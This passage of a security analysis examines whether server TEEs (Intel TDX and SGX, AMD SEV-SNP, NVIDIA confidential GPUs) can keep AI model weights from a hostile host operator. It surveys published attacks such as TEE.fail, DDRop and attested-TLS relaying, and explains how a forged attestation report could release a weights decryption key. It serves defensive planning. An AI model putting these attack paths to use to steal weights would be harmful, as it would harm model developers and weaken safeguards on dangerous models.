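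The last steps can take a long time. AMD released the microcode fix for StackWarp in July 2025. About sixteen months later, Debian's page for the flaw, *CVE-2025-29943*, still listed the microcode packages in two released versions, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable, while the versions in development had the fix. A smaller host might wait for Debian, but a large cloud provider probably doesn't, so the delay is weak evidence about the state of a large provider's servers.

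A developer can check remotely for some of these fixes. For StackWarp and Fabricked, AMD publishes the minimum version numbers that should appear in the attestation report, and a key service can reject any machine with lower ones. But AMD published the numbers for Fabricked in April 2026, about four months after it released the fixes. During those months, a developer could have routinely required the newest firmware, but without knowing of a specific reason to do so. Mior was published before the planned release date of the platform firmware.

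### Recurrence, use and the bias of the record

Researchers published at least seven attacks on SEV-SNP between October 2025 and November 2026. Several targeted components that AMD had already patched. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupted the Reverse Map Table during start-up, each through a different flaw, and the Mior paper reports that the fix for Fabricked does not affect its attack. SKYFALL exploited gaps in the fixes for the Transient Scheduler Attacks. In February 2026, AMD disclosed further flaws found in internal and outside audits, including one in an on-chip debug interface with a severity score of 8.7 (AMD, 2026).

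A model may stay in service for a year or longer, so its developer should expect at least one more break of this sort while the weights are on rented machines. Installing every update promptly shortens the exposure, but it cannot protect the weights between the discovery of a flaw and AMD's fix. An operator who found a flaw privately would have no reason to report it.

It is not known whether anyone has used these attacks against a customer. The published demonstrations took place on the researchers' own servers, and the attacks described in the accounts of StackWarp and SKYFALL targeted keys, logins and test machines, not model weights. A customer would have few ways to notice a host reading memory from outside the virtual machine, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A cloud provider caught doing this would lose its business, which deters the company more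 than it deters a single employee or an intruder.

The record also depends heavily on what a few people chose to study. Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich worked on Heckler, Heracles, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. If they had spent those years on Intel's processors, the table might look very different. XCA says that Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX or to Arm's equivalent, because neither relies on a separate security processor like the PSP. This is a sound reason to think that TDX avoids that family of attacks, but not that it is safe. Foreshadow and Downfall were both Intel flaws, and Heckler worked on TDX. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. A developer who moves from AMD to Intel avoids most of the 2026 attacks in the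 table, but fewer people have tried to break TDX in this way.

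## Physical attacks and forged attestation

On a rented server, the potential attacker is the host operator, which controls entry to the building, employs the technicians and buys the machines, so its staff can open a server's case without being questioned. Most threat models treat such physical attacks as unlikely because they assume the server's owner keeps attackers out of the room.

A developer who trusts the cloud company may still worry about people who can reach its hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) mentions technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who tamper with parts in transit, and governments that compel access.

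Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threat models of their server TEEs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres where the operator guards the hardware, but many customers adopt them so that they don't have to trust the operator. Developers who want to keep weights from the host are among these customers.

### Giving up freshness to protect more memory

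A processor that encrypts its memory can offer up to three guarantees. Confidentiality means an outsider cannot read the contents. Integrity means the processor detects if someone alters the contents, and freshness means it always reads back the latest value it wrote.

Freshness is the hardest to provide. Suppose a program writes 5 to an address and later overwrites it with 9. An attacker who saved the first ciphertext and any check code stored with it can put them back. Both are genuine, so the processor finds no error and the program reads 5.

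To detect this, the processor needs a record of the latest write that the attacker cannot change. The first version of SGX used a tree of counters, with the top level inside the chip. Intel gave up the tree on servers because the counters took up memory and fetching them used bandwidth that programs needed, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel. Each extra level of the tree multiplied the memory it could cover by eight. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte. That 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels.

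Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access. Intel added other checks to keep hostile software out. A marker in the memory's error-correction space shows which data an enclave wrote, and firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place. The table shows what remains against someone with access to the hardware. The first two columns follow Johnson and colleagues, and the last two follow Intel (2026), which covers both SGX and TDX:

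| Physical attack | First SGX | Server SGX, 2021 | Default mode, 2026 | Optional integrity mode, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the contents | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Altering the contents | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Restoring old contents | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

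The optional mode stores a short check code with each 64-byte line of memory. The code reveals altered data, but it doesn't reveal when an attacker puts back an old line along with its old code. Intel keeps the codes in space that servers otherwise use for error correction, so the mode needs no extra bandwidth but makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

The memory encryption only partly protects confidentiality because it is deterministic. Someone who watches the memory change can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings.

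### Interposers from 2019 to 2026

An interposer is a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and observes or alters the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019, conference version 2020) describes an attack that recorded only the addresses on the memory bus of an SGX machine, which memory encryption left exposed. The attack recovered secrets about as accurately as attacks that track page accesses, while disturbing the victim much less. Data-oblivious code would have stopped it, and the paper lists oblivious access as a defence but describes oblivious RAM as slow.

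Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that the equipment costs about $170,000. Companies that built services on TEEs often argued that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive instruments.

In autumn 2025, two attacks on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, undermined that argument. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key with about $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory accesses with a board that cost less than €50. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that Battering RAM could read and write SGX enclave memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the Battering RAM team, but KU Leuven says that Battering RAM still works because the weakness is in the hardware design.

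TEE.fail followed on 28 October 2025 and extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, and also controlled the server's operating system. They extracted the key that an Intel server uses to certify its attestation keys, even though Intel's service rated the server as fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report.

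Researchers attacked an AMD Zen 5 server using an interposer on its memory bus. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but the interposer reads the same ciphertext from the bus. By comparing ciphertexts, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, even though the code they attacked was constant-time.

The fall in price from $170,000 to under $1,000 overstates how much cheaper the same measurement became, because the TEE.fail equipment could observe only one of at least sixteen memory channels and had to slow down the memory bus. An attacker who needs only a key can accept both limits.

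DDRop, an attack which De Meulemeester and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a board that drops chosen memory writes, so the processor reads an older value as if it were current. The board can be installed in minutes, and the attack does not need a slower bus or bulky equipment. The parts cost $159 per system, excluding research and assembly, and the team has released the designs. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS.

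De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two consequences on Intel TDX:

- In the default mode, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and then restored the original data. Each attempt to set the debug flag had a 50% chance of success. The victim's attestation status didn't change.
- In both modes, they started a virtual machine of their own and replaced the record of what it had booted with that of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report that contained the false record.

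The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to use an interposer to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also interferes with virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the two results above concern Intel.

| Attack | Made public | Cost of equipment | What the attacker obtained | Would oblivious code have stopped it? |
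|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip bus attack | December 2019 | About $170,000 | Memory addresses in SGX | Yes |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | No |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | SGX memory contents, forged SEV-SNP attestation | No |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation keys, signing keys on SEV-SNP | No |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | TDX memory contents, forged TDX attestation | No |

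### The makers' answers

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness in current processors that TEE.fail exploited. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and announces no mitigations. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine.

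In response to Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. Kovacs reported that Intel also pointed to Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon processors that can provide additional protection. It lets different virtual machines use different keys, which limits what an attacker can decrypt. But TDX's default mode uses this same encryption, and Intel says that mode does not stop a physical attacker from restoring old memory contents.

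Like AMD, Intel suggests that programmers mix a new random value into sensitive data on every write. This uses extra memory and does not provide freshness.

### From a forged report to every weight

The most important result of TEE.fail for a model developer is that a forged TDX report let Chuang and colleagues present an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They were testing dstack, a kit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

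The attackers forged the report that attests to the confidential virtual machine. A remote party relies on that virtual machine to show that the GPU is attached to it. The GPU's own report was genuine, so the attackers did not need to break the GPU's signing key.

The same weakness would defeat key release, although the researchers did not steal a model's weights. An operator who forges the report chooses the public key in it and holds the matching private key. The operator can therefore decrypt the key service's reply, use the released key to decrypt the file already in its storage, and obtain every weight exactly.

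Side-channel attacks have not scaled to the number of weights in a large model. An operator who forges an attestation report, however, can obtain a key of perhaps 256 bits that decrypts the whole weight file, whatever its size. Data-oblivious code does not prevent this, because the operator does not need to run the model in the TEE.

An attestation key from one genuine machine can sign reports about programs on any other, so a forger doesn't have to tamper with the server meant to run the model. A thief could buy a server, extract its key at home and answer the developer's key service from there. If the service accepts any up-to-date Intel machine, the cloud provider's physical security would not prevent this. The thief would still need the encrypted weights file, which is easier to get than the decryption key because developers don't rely on keeping the ciphertext secret.

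DDRop gives an operator two other ways to get the weights. The first is to run a rogue virtual machine with a false boot record, which could pass the key service's check without anyone extracting an attestation key. The second, which works only in TDX's default mode, is to wait until a legitimate virtual machine has received the key from that service, then switch the machine into debug mode and copy its memory.

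Better attestation alone would not be enough to protect the weights. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose validators all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. They read one node's private key through the interposer, without forging anything, and used it to obtain the master key. A developer who gives the same weights key to hundreds of rented servers takes a similar risk, because an attacker could get the key by compromising the least protected server.

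### Relayed connections

A genuine report can also mislead a developer if it describes a machine other than the one the developer is connected to. Attested TLS adds a TEE's report to TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined designs that send the report while the two sides are still setting up the connection.

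Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while an attacker on another machine reads the traffic. They told the first affected company in October 2025, and the flaw received the public identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues considered both companies' implementations still vulnerable.

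The attack is hard to carry out because, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key from the server, through physical access, transient execution or a side channel. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make the key predictable, and mention a flaw in the random-number instruction of some Zen 5 processors.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the fault lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. The argument is sound, although Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative. Sardar and colleagues also recommend changing the protocol, so that the server attests after the connection is set up and its report depends on a secret that only the two sides share. Privasys, another affected company, made this change in September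 2026.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix for services whose software cannot be changed. The proposed system, TLSLatch, holds back outgoing traffic until it has verified that the server's half of the key exchange came from the protected virtual machine.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5, higher than the scores for Staleus and Fabricked. This comparison is unconvincing because such scores are a poor guide to the danger from a hostile host, and WireTap and TEE.fail have no score.

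Relaying threatens users' prompts more than weights. A client that trusts the wrong connection may send prompts through it for hours. During key release, an attacker relaying the traffic would see only ciphertext, because the key service encrypts its reply under the public key in the attestation report. An attacker who has extracted the matching private key can read the reply without relaying anything.

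### Locked rooms, inspections and revoked keys

The usual defense against interposers is to guard the building. A post on a blockchain forum, *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, quotes WireTap's researchers as saying there are no current mitigations "besides running servers in secure physical environments". Guards and cameras keep strangers out, but the operator controls them, so they don't protect the weights from the operator.

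A provider can make theft harder for a single employee by giving different people physical access to the servers and control of the hypervisor and BIOS. DDRop requires both, because it needs one short visit to the server followed by an attack entirely in software. A dishonest technician would therefore need an accomplice. This separation does not protect a developer from a provider whose management orders the theft, or from a government that can compel several employees at once.

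Inspections might find an installed device. TEE.fail slowed the memory bus, which was a possible warning sign, but DDRop runs at full speed. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers interposers on the connection to a separate security chip called a TPM, but not on the memory bus. Even a reliable inspection method would help a developer only if someone other than the operator did the inspection or could check its result.

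Once Intel knows that someone has extracted a machine's key, it can revoke the certificate, and key services that check for revoked certificates will then reject reports signed with that key. But somebody first has to discover the extraction, and the key extracted in TEE.fail came from a machine in good standing. Revocation also cannot recover weights that a thief has already decrypted, though it can protect later models.

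### Proof of where the machine is

Several schemes let a developer check who manages a server before sending it a secret. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes one and compares it with its rivals:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs the machine's identifier | SGX and TDX |
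| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider certifies a TPM, which the scheme ties to the TEE | Confidential virtual machines with a TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations keep a joint register of chips and places | Machines that members have verified |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs the identifiers of its own chips | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |

TEE Anchor relies on an identifier unique to each processor. The organisation that manages the server signs the identifier once. Later, the key service compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, and rejects the machine if they differ. This added about 5 milliseconds to verification in Sakurai's tests, while the TPM-based scheme takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to obtain the extra evidence. Sakurai tested Arm's version only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

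*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a standard format for Intel's version. It lets a customer learn who owns the machine without trusting the attestation service or anything the machine reports about itself.

These schemes work well against an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a server at home, because no cloud provider has endorsed that server's processor and the identifiers do not match. Sakurai argues that proof of affiliation also mitigates relay attacks, assuming that the temporary private key can leak only through physical access. OpenCVE lists other ways the key could leak, which makes that assumption doubtful.

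Proof of location protects much less against the operator. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance as combining trust in the chip manufacturer with trust in the data-centre operator. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The developer learns that the server is in the provider's building, but this doesn't help if the provider is the suspected attacker. The false boot record from DDRop would also pass a location check, because the report comes from a genuine, endorsed processor and is false only in its description of the software.

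A stricter version would endorse only machines that an independent party has inspected. Proof of Cloud partly does this. Its members witness machines in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags and vote on additions to the register. This process is expensive, and it doesn't rule out an interposer installed after the inspection unless the tags reliably reveal tampering.

### Memory inside the GPU package

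In all these attacks, the interposer sits between the processor and removable memory modules. A data-centre GPU has no such connection to its HBM because both are in one package, and opening the package would probably destroy the chip. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* suggested that memory inside the package might reduce the need for protection against untrusted memory chips, though it considered such memory expensive.

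The package therefore protects weights already in the GPU. But the confidential virtual machine usually handles both the key and the decrypted weights first, and an operator can attack its memory instead, which is in ordinary DDR5 modules. HBM also offers no protection if the developer accepts a forged report and sends the key to a machine with no working TEE.

Chip makers would have to build freshness back into memory encryption to close the gap in the modules themselves. Chuang and colleagues call for research on doing this for large memories. As of 2026, Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for such hardware, and notes that Intel discontinued the client version of SGX partly because of its performance, although that version resisted these attacks.

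## What chip makers promise and what weight owners add

A chip maker's threat model lists the attacks the maker promises to stop. If researchers find a way to carry out one of these attacks, the maker is expected to fix the flaw. It can decline to fix flaws that allow other attacks, as Intel and AMD did with interposers. A developer who wants to keep weights from the host operator therefore has to find out which attacks no maker has agreed to stop.

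| What the attacker does | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or alters protected memory with host software | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Watches caches and pages with host software | Left to the programmer | Out of scope | Not discussed |
| Attacks the hardware directly | Partly in scope for reading memory, out of scope for restoring old contents | In scope only for "offline" attacks | In scope if "basic", out of scope if "sophisticated" |
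| Stops the service | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise availability. Intel explains in its security specification for Linux guests that the host controls all of a guest's resources and so can always deny it service. Gu and colleagues describe the same exclusion for AMD's and NVIDIA's systems. An operator who stops a service learns nothing about the weights, so this exclusion threatens the developer's business more than its secrets. However, control over processor time also lets a host interrupt a program repeatedly to observe it, as SGX-Step does.

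### Side channels left to the programmer

Intel responded to TDXRay in April 2026 by calling the technique "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources. It added that software inside the TEE can mitigate such attacks by following Intel's guidance.

One of Intel's own safeguards makes the leak more precise. On TDX processors, a memory location can have several addresses, one for each encryption key. To stop the host from using a second address to attack protected data, the processors allow only one version of the data in the cache at a time. Intel acknowledges in a paper that a host can exploit this rule to track a guest's accesses down to a single cache line. The paper recommends "data/secret dependent memory accesses" as the remedy, which must be a misprint for "independent".

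In its replies to researchers, AMD refers to a table in a January 2020 white paper, which it still lists on its developer page next to documents from March 2026. Rust Digger, a website about software written in Rust, reproduces part of the table. According to that part, no version of SEV protects against Prime+Probe, tracking through page tables or fingerprinting through performance counters. However, Singh, presenting SEV-SNP for AMD, listed "certain speculative side channel attacks" among the things it prevents.

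AMD's guide to timing and power side channels (2026) describes the programmer's share of the work. AMD gives the usual rules about branches and table lookups, and also warns that compilers can remove protections. It suggests switching off optimisation for critical code and testing the result with tools that look for timing differences. Switching off optimisation is practical for the routine that decrypts the weights file, but it would make matrix multiplication very slow. The guide's examples come from cryptography and small lookup functions, and it doesn't discuss neural networks.

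The guide also contains a mistake in its sample function for comparing two values in constant time. The function never initializes its result to zero, so it could report that two identical values differ. Since even a chip maker's short example can contain such an error, developers should test their oblivious code for correctness as well as for leaks.

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur use the section on side-channel attacks to discuss the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage a server remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU gives the controller basic health information but no access to customers' data. NVIDIA also disables a common debugging port. These are useful precautions against an operator, but they only close direct routes to the data. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention that performance counters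 are disabled, but they don't otherwise discuss what an operator could learn from timing or access patterns, or explain how to write GPU code that avoids such leaks.

Outside reviews may not cover attacks that leak memory-access patterns. Google left them out when it examined version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software, while acknowledging that the risk was known. A developer could read that Google had reviewed TDX and wrongly conclude that the review covered what the host can observe.

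### Disagreement about interposers

According to a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA aims to stop anyone who attaches an interposer to the PCIe bus or DDR memory from obtaining data or code. The paper calls these basic physical attacks and does not define where sophisticated ones begin.

The claim is well founded for PCIe, where NVIDIA encrypts the traffic, but wrong for DDR memory on current servers. Those modules belong to the CPU, and according to the white paper, the CPU maker's technology protects the data in them. Intel promises only partial confidentiality against a physical attacker, and AMD promises no protection against attacks on the memory bus. NVIDIA published this version in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, but a developer who read only NVIDIA's document would still expect protection that neither CPU maker offers.

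AMD's promise about physical access is much narrower. Singh limits it to "offline" attacks such as the cold-boot attack, in which a thief cuts the power and reads what remains in the memory modules. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to mitigate an attack that requires access to the motherboard, again because it falls outside the threat model.

The makers' marketing can obscure these limits. Kodalapura, who writes for Intel's security research group, describes TDX as a response to adversaries "ranging from malicious insiders to compromised hypervisors". TDX is meant to stop an insider who works through the hypervisor, but it offers much less protection against one who can open the server's case. A host operator employs people with both kinds of access.

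### Weights on a customer's own machines

NVIDIA presents confidential computing as a way for developers to give weights to people they do not trust. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls theft by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers. It states that the model is never exposed to the host in readable form when keys are released after attestation. The article lists several threats that its design does not protect against, including application bugs, denial of service and insecure networks or storage. The list omits side channels and physical attacks, although these are the infrastructure owner's best ways to steal the weights.

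NVIDIA also publishes a reference design for frontier developers that want to run their models on customers' premises. Customers keep their data in-house, while the developer keeps "exclusive control" of the weights. NVIDIA writes that this protects the model from the data owner and the platform operator. Interposers are easiest to use in such a deployment, because the customer has the server in its own building for as long as it likes. The CPU makers' threat models do not support a promise as broad as NVIDIA's.

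NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which an AI lab rents a whole server and runs the host software itself. The lab then has to trust its own administrators, but the server's owner no longer controls the hypervisor. Most of the software attacks from 2025 and 2026 start from the hypervisor, so this would make them harder for the owner. The owner could still attach a device to the memory bus.

NVIDIA reports that the speech company Deepgram, working with the security company Fortanix, already uses confidential GPUs to keep the weights of its voice models encrypted during inference. This shows demand for the protection, but not whether it works against a determined server operator.

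### Separate requirements for weights and prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the protection of the model and the protection of users' data as independent goals. A service can provide either without the other, and each needs its own design:

| | Weights and architecture | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to keep out | The service provider and users | The service provider and the model owner |
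| How the secret enters the TEE | As an encrypted file, whose key arrives after attestation | As messages that the user encrypts and only the TEE can decrypt |
| What the secret's owner has to check | That the authorised program receives the weights and does not copy them elsewhere | That the program is the real inference service and does not keep the data (optional) |
| Result of skipping the check | A malicious program could receive the weights | Users have to trust the model owner |

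Both sides need to know what the program in the TEE does, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read its source code. The program should work with many models and contain no secrets of its own. Each party should also be able to confirm that the running program matches the source. One way is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file.

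A developer who relies on data-oblivious code could inspect the compiled file for branches that depend on weights, and then use attestation to confirm that the server runs that exact file.

Each location for the key service has a drawback. The cloud provider's service is convenient but lets the provider bypass the checks. A service on the developer's machines avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and verify attestation reports correctly. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. This removes the exposed connection but makes the TEE's memory even more valuable to an attacker who can read it.

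Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend several further precautions:

- The developer should withdraw key access from old versions of the program. An attacker could otherwise start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation and steal the weights.
- For especially dangerous models, the key service can stay offline except when a server needs to load the weights.
- One key should not protect too many copies of a model.
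- Even the encrypted file needs protection, because a thief could store it until a key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

The last precaution matters more now that attackers can forge attestation reports.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design assumes that a hostile party may control everything outside the TEE, but it also requires the service provider to guarantee that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key. This is a weakness when the provider is the attacker, because the provider is the party best placed to extract the key.

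The guide also lists protection against side channels as a benefit of hardware isolation. Later, it lists cache attacks as a hardware risk and advises developers to install patches promptly. But Intel and AMD have decided to leave it to software to prevent these cache leaks, so a developer could install every patch and remain exposed. The guide does not tell developers to write inference code whose memory accesses don't depend on the weights.

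### RAND's condition

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that can withstand attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends these levels for models whose theft would be dangerous. It strongly recommends confidential computing at both, when the technology is available, and sets three requirements:

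- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in the TEE and stays there.
- The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and uses the weights only as the workload requires.

Developers can meet the requirement for audited code through careful engineering. Keeping the key in the TEE is harder, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage. But developers cannot add physical protection to processors they rent. Intel and AMD themselves say that TDX and SEV-SNP do not fully protect against someone who attaches a device to the memory bus of a running server. Current server TEEs therefore appear to fall short of RAND's requirement if the operator is the suspected thief.

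RAND's security levels apply to the whole system around the weights, and confidential computing is only one part of that system, so recommending it does not imply that a TEE can stop a nation-state. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, including the TEE, which suggests that RAND does not expect the TEE to protect the weights on its own.

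### Raising the cost or stopping the operator

The case for using TEEs anyway is that they make theft more expensive and reduce the number of people who could carry it out. The goal in the Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, is only to make an attack by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable". Any administrator with access to the host can copy the weights from memory unless a TEE protects them, in which case the thief needs an unpatched flaw or a device inside the server. A provider can also make attacks such as DDRop harder by dividing the necessary powers among different employees.

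Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in TEEs, reasons in a similar way. Its *T-time attack analysis* assessed an attack that uses page faults to time sensitive code. It concluded that the company's products were not directly affected because Flashbots trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. Flashbots still planned to check that the code handling its keys runs in constant time. It therefore treats the TEE as additional protection when using a provider it already trusts.

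The opposing view is that current hardware cannot resist an operator who has custody of the machine and a state's backing. Such an operator can practise on identical servers, replace parts and wait for the next flaw. It can also order employees to cooperate, so dividing powers among them doesn't help. ANSSI's conclusion about hostile administrators supports this view, as do Intel's and AMD's exclusions, since neither company claims to stop a well-prepared attacker with physical access to the running hardware.

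The two views are compatible to a large extent. A TEE can stop a curious administrator and fail against an intelligence service that controls the data centre. The remaining disagreements are about facts that researchers have not settled:

- *The real cost of an attack.* The parts for an interposer are cheap, but those who see TEEs as a useful barrier can point to the skill required. Sceptics can answer that the DDRop team published its designs, so the next attacker needs less of it. Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to steal a large model's weights this way from a working data centre.
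- *The chance of detection.* Dividing powers among employees deters theft only if someone would notice an extra device or an unexplained visit to a rack. The provider keeps the records that would show this, and the customer usually cannot inspect them.
- *The time between flaws.* It is unclear whether the researchers who keep breaking SEV-SNP are using up a limited supply of flaws or whether a well-funded group could find a new one whenever it needed to.

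The sceptics have the stronger argument about cost when the attacker is a state. Even if a theft took a team of specialists a year, it would cost much less than training a frontier model. A single dishonest employee might not be able to manage the same effort, which is a good reason to use a TEE even if it would not stop the employer.

Cases of real theft would help settle these questions. The research papers and makers' notices on the attacks described so far report demonstrations, not thefts of weights from a customer's TEE. But neither would normally record a theft, because the papers are meant to document flaws and the notices to tell customers about fixes.
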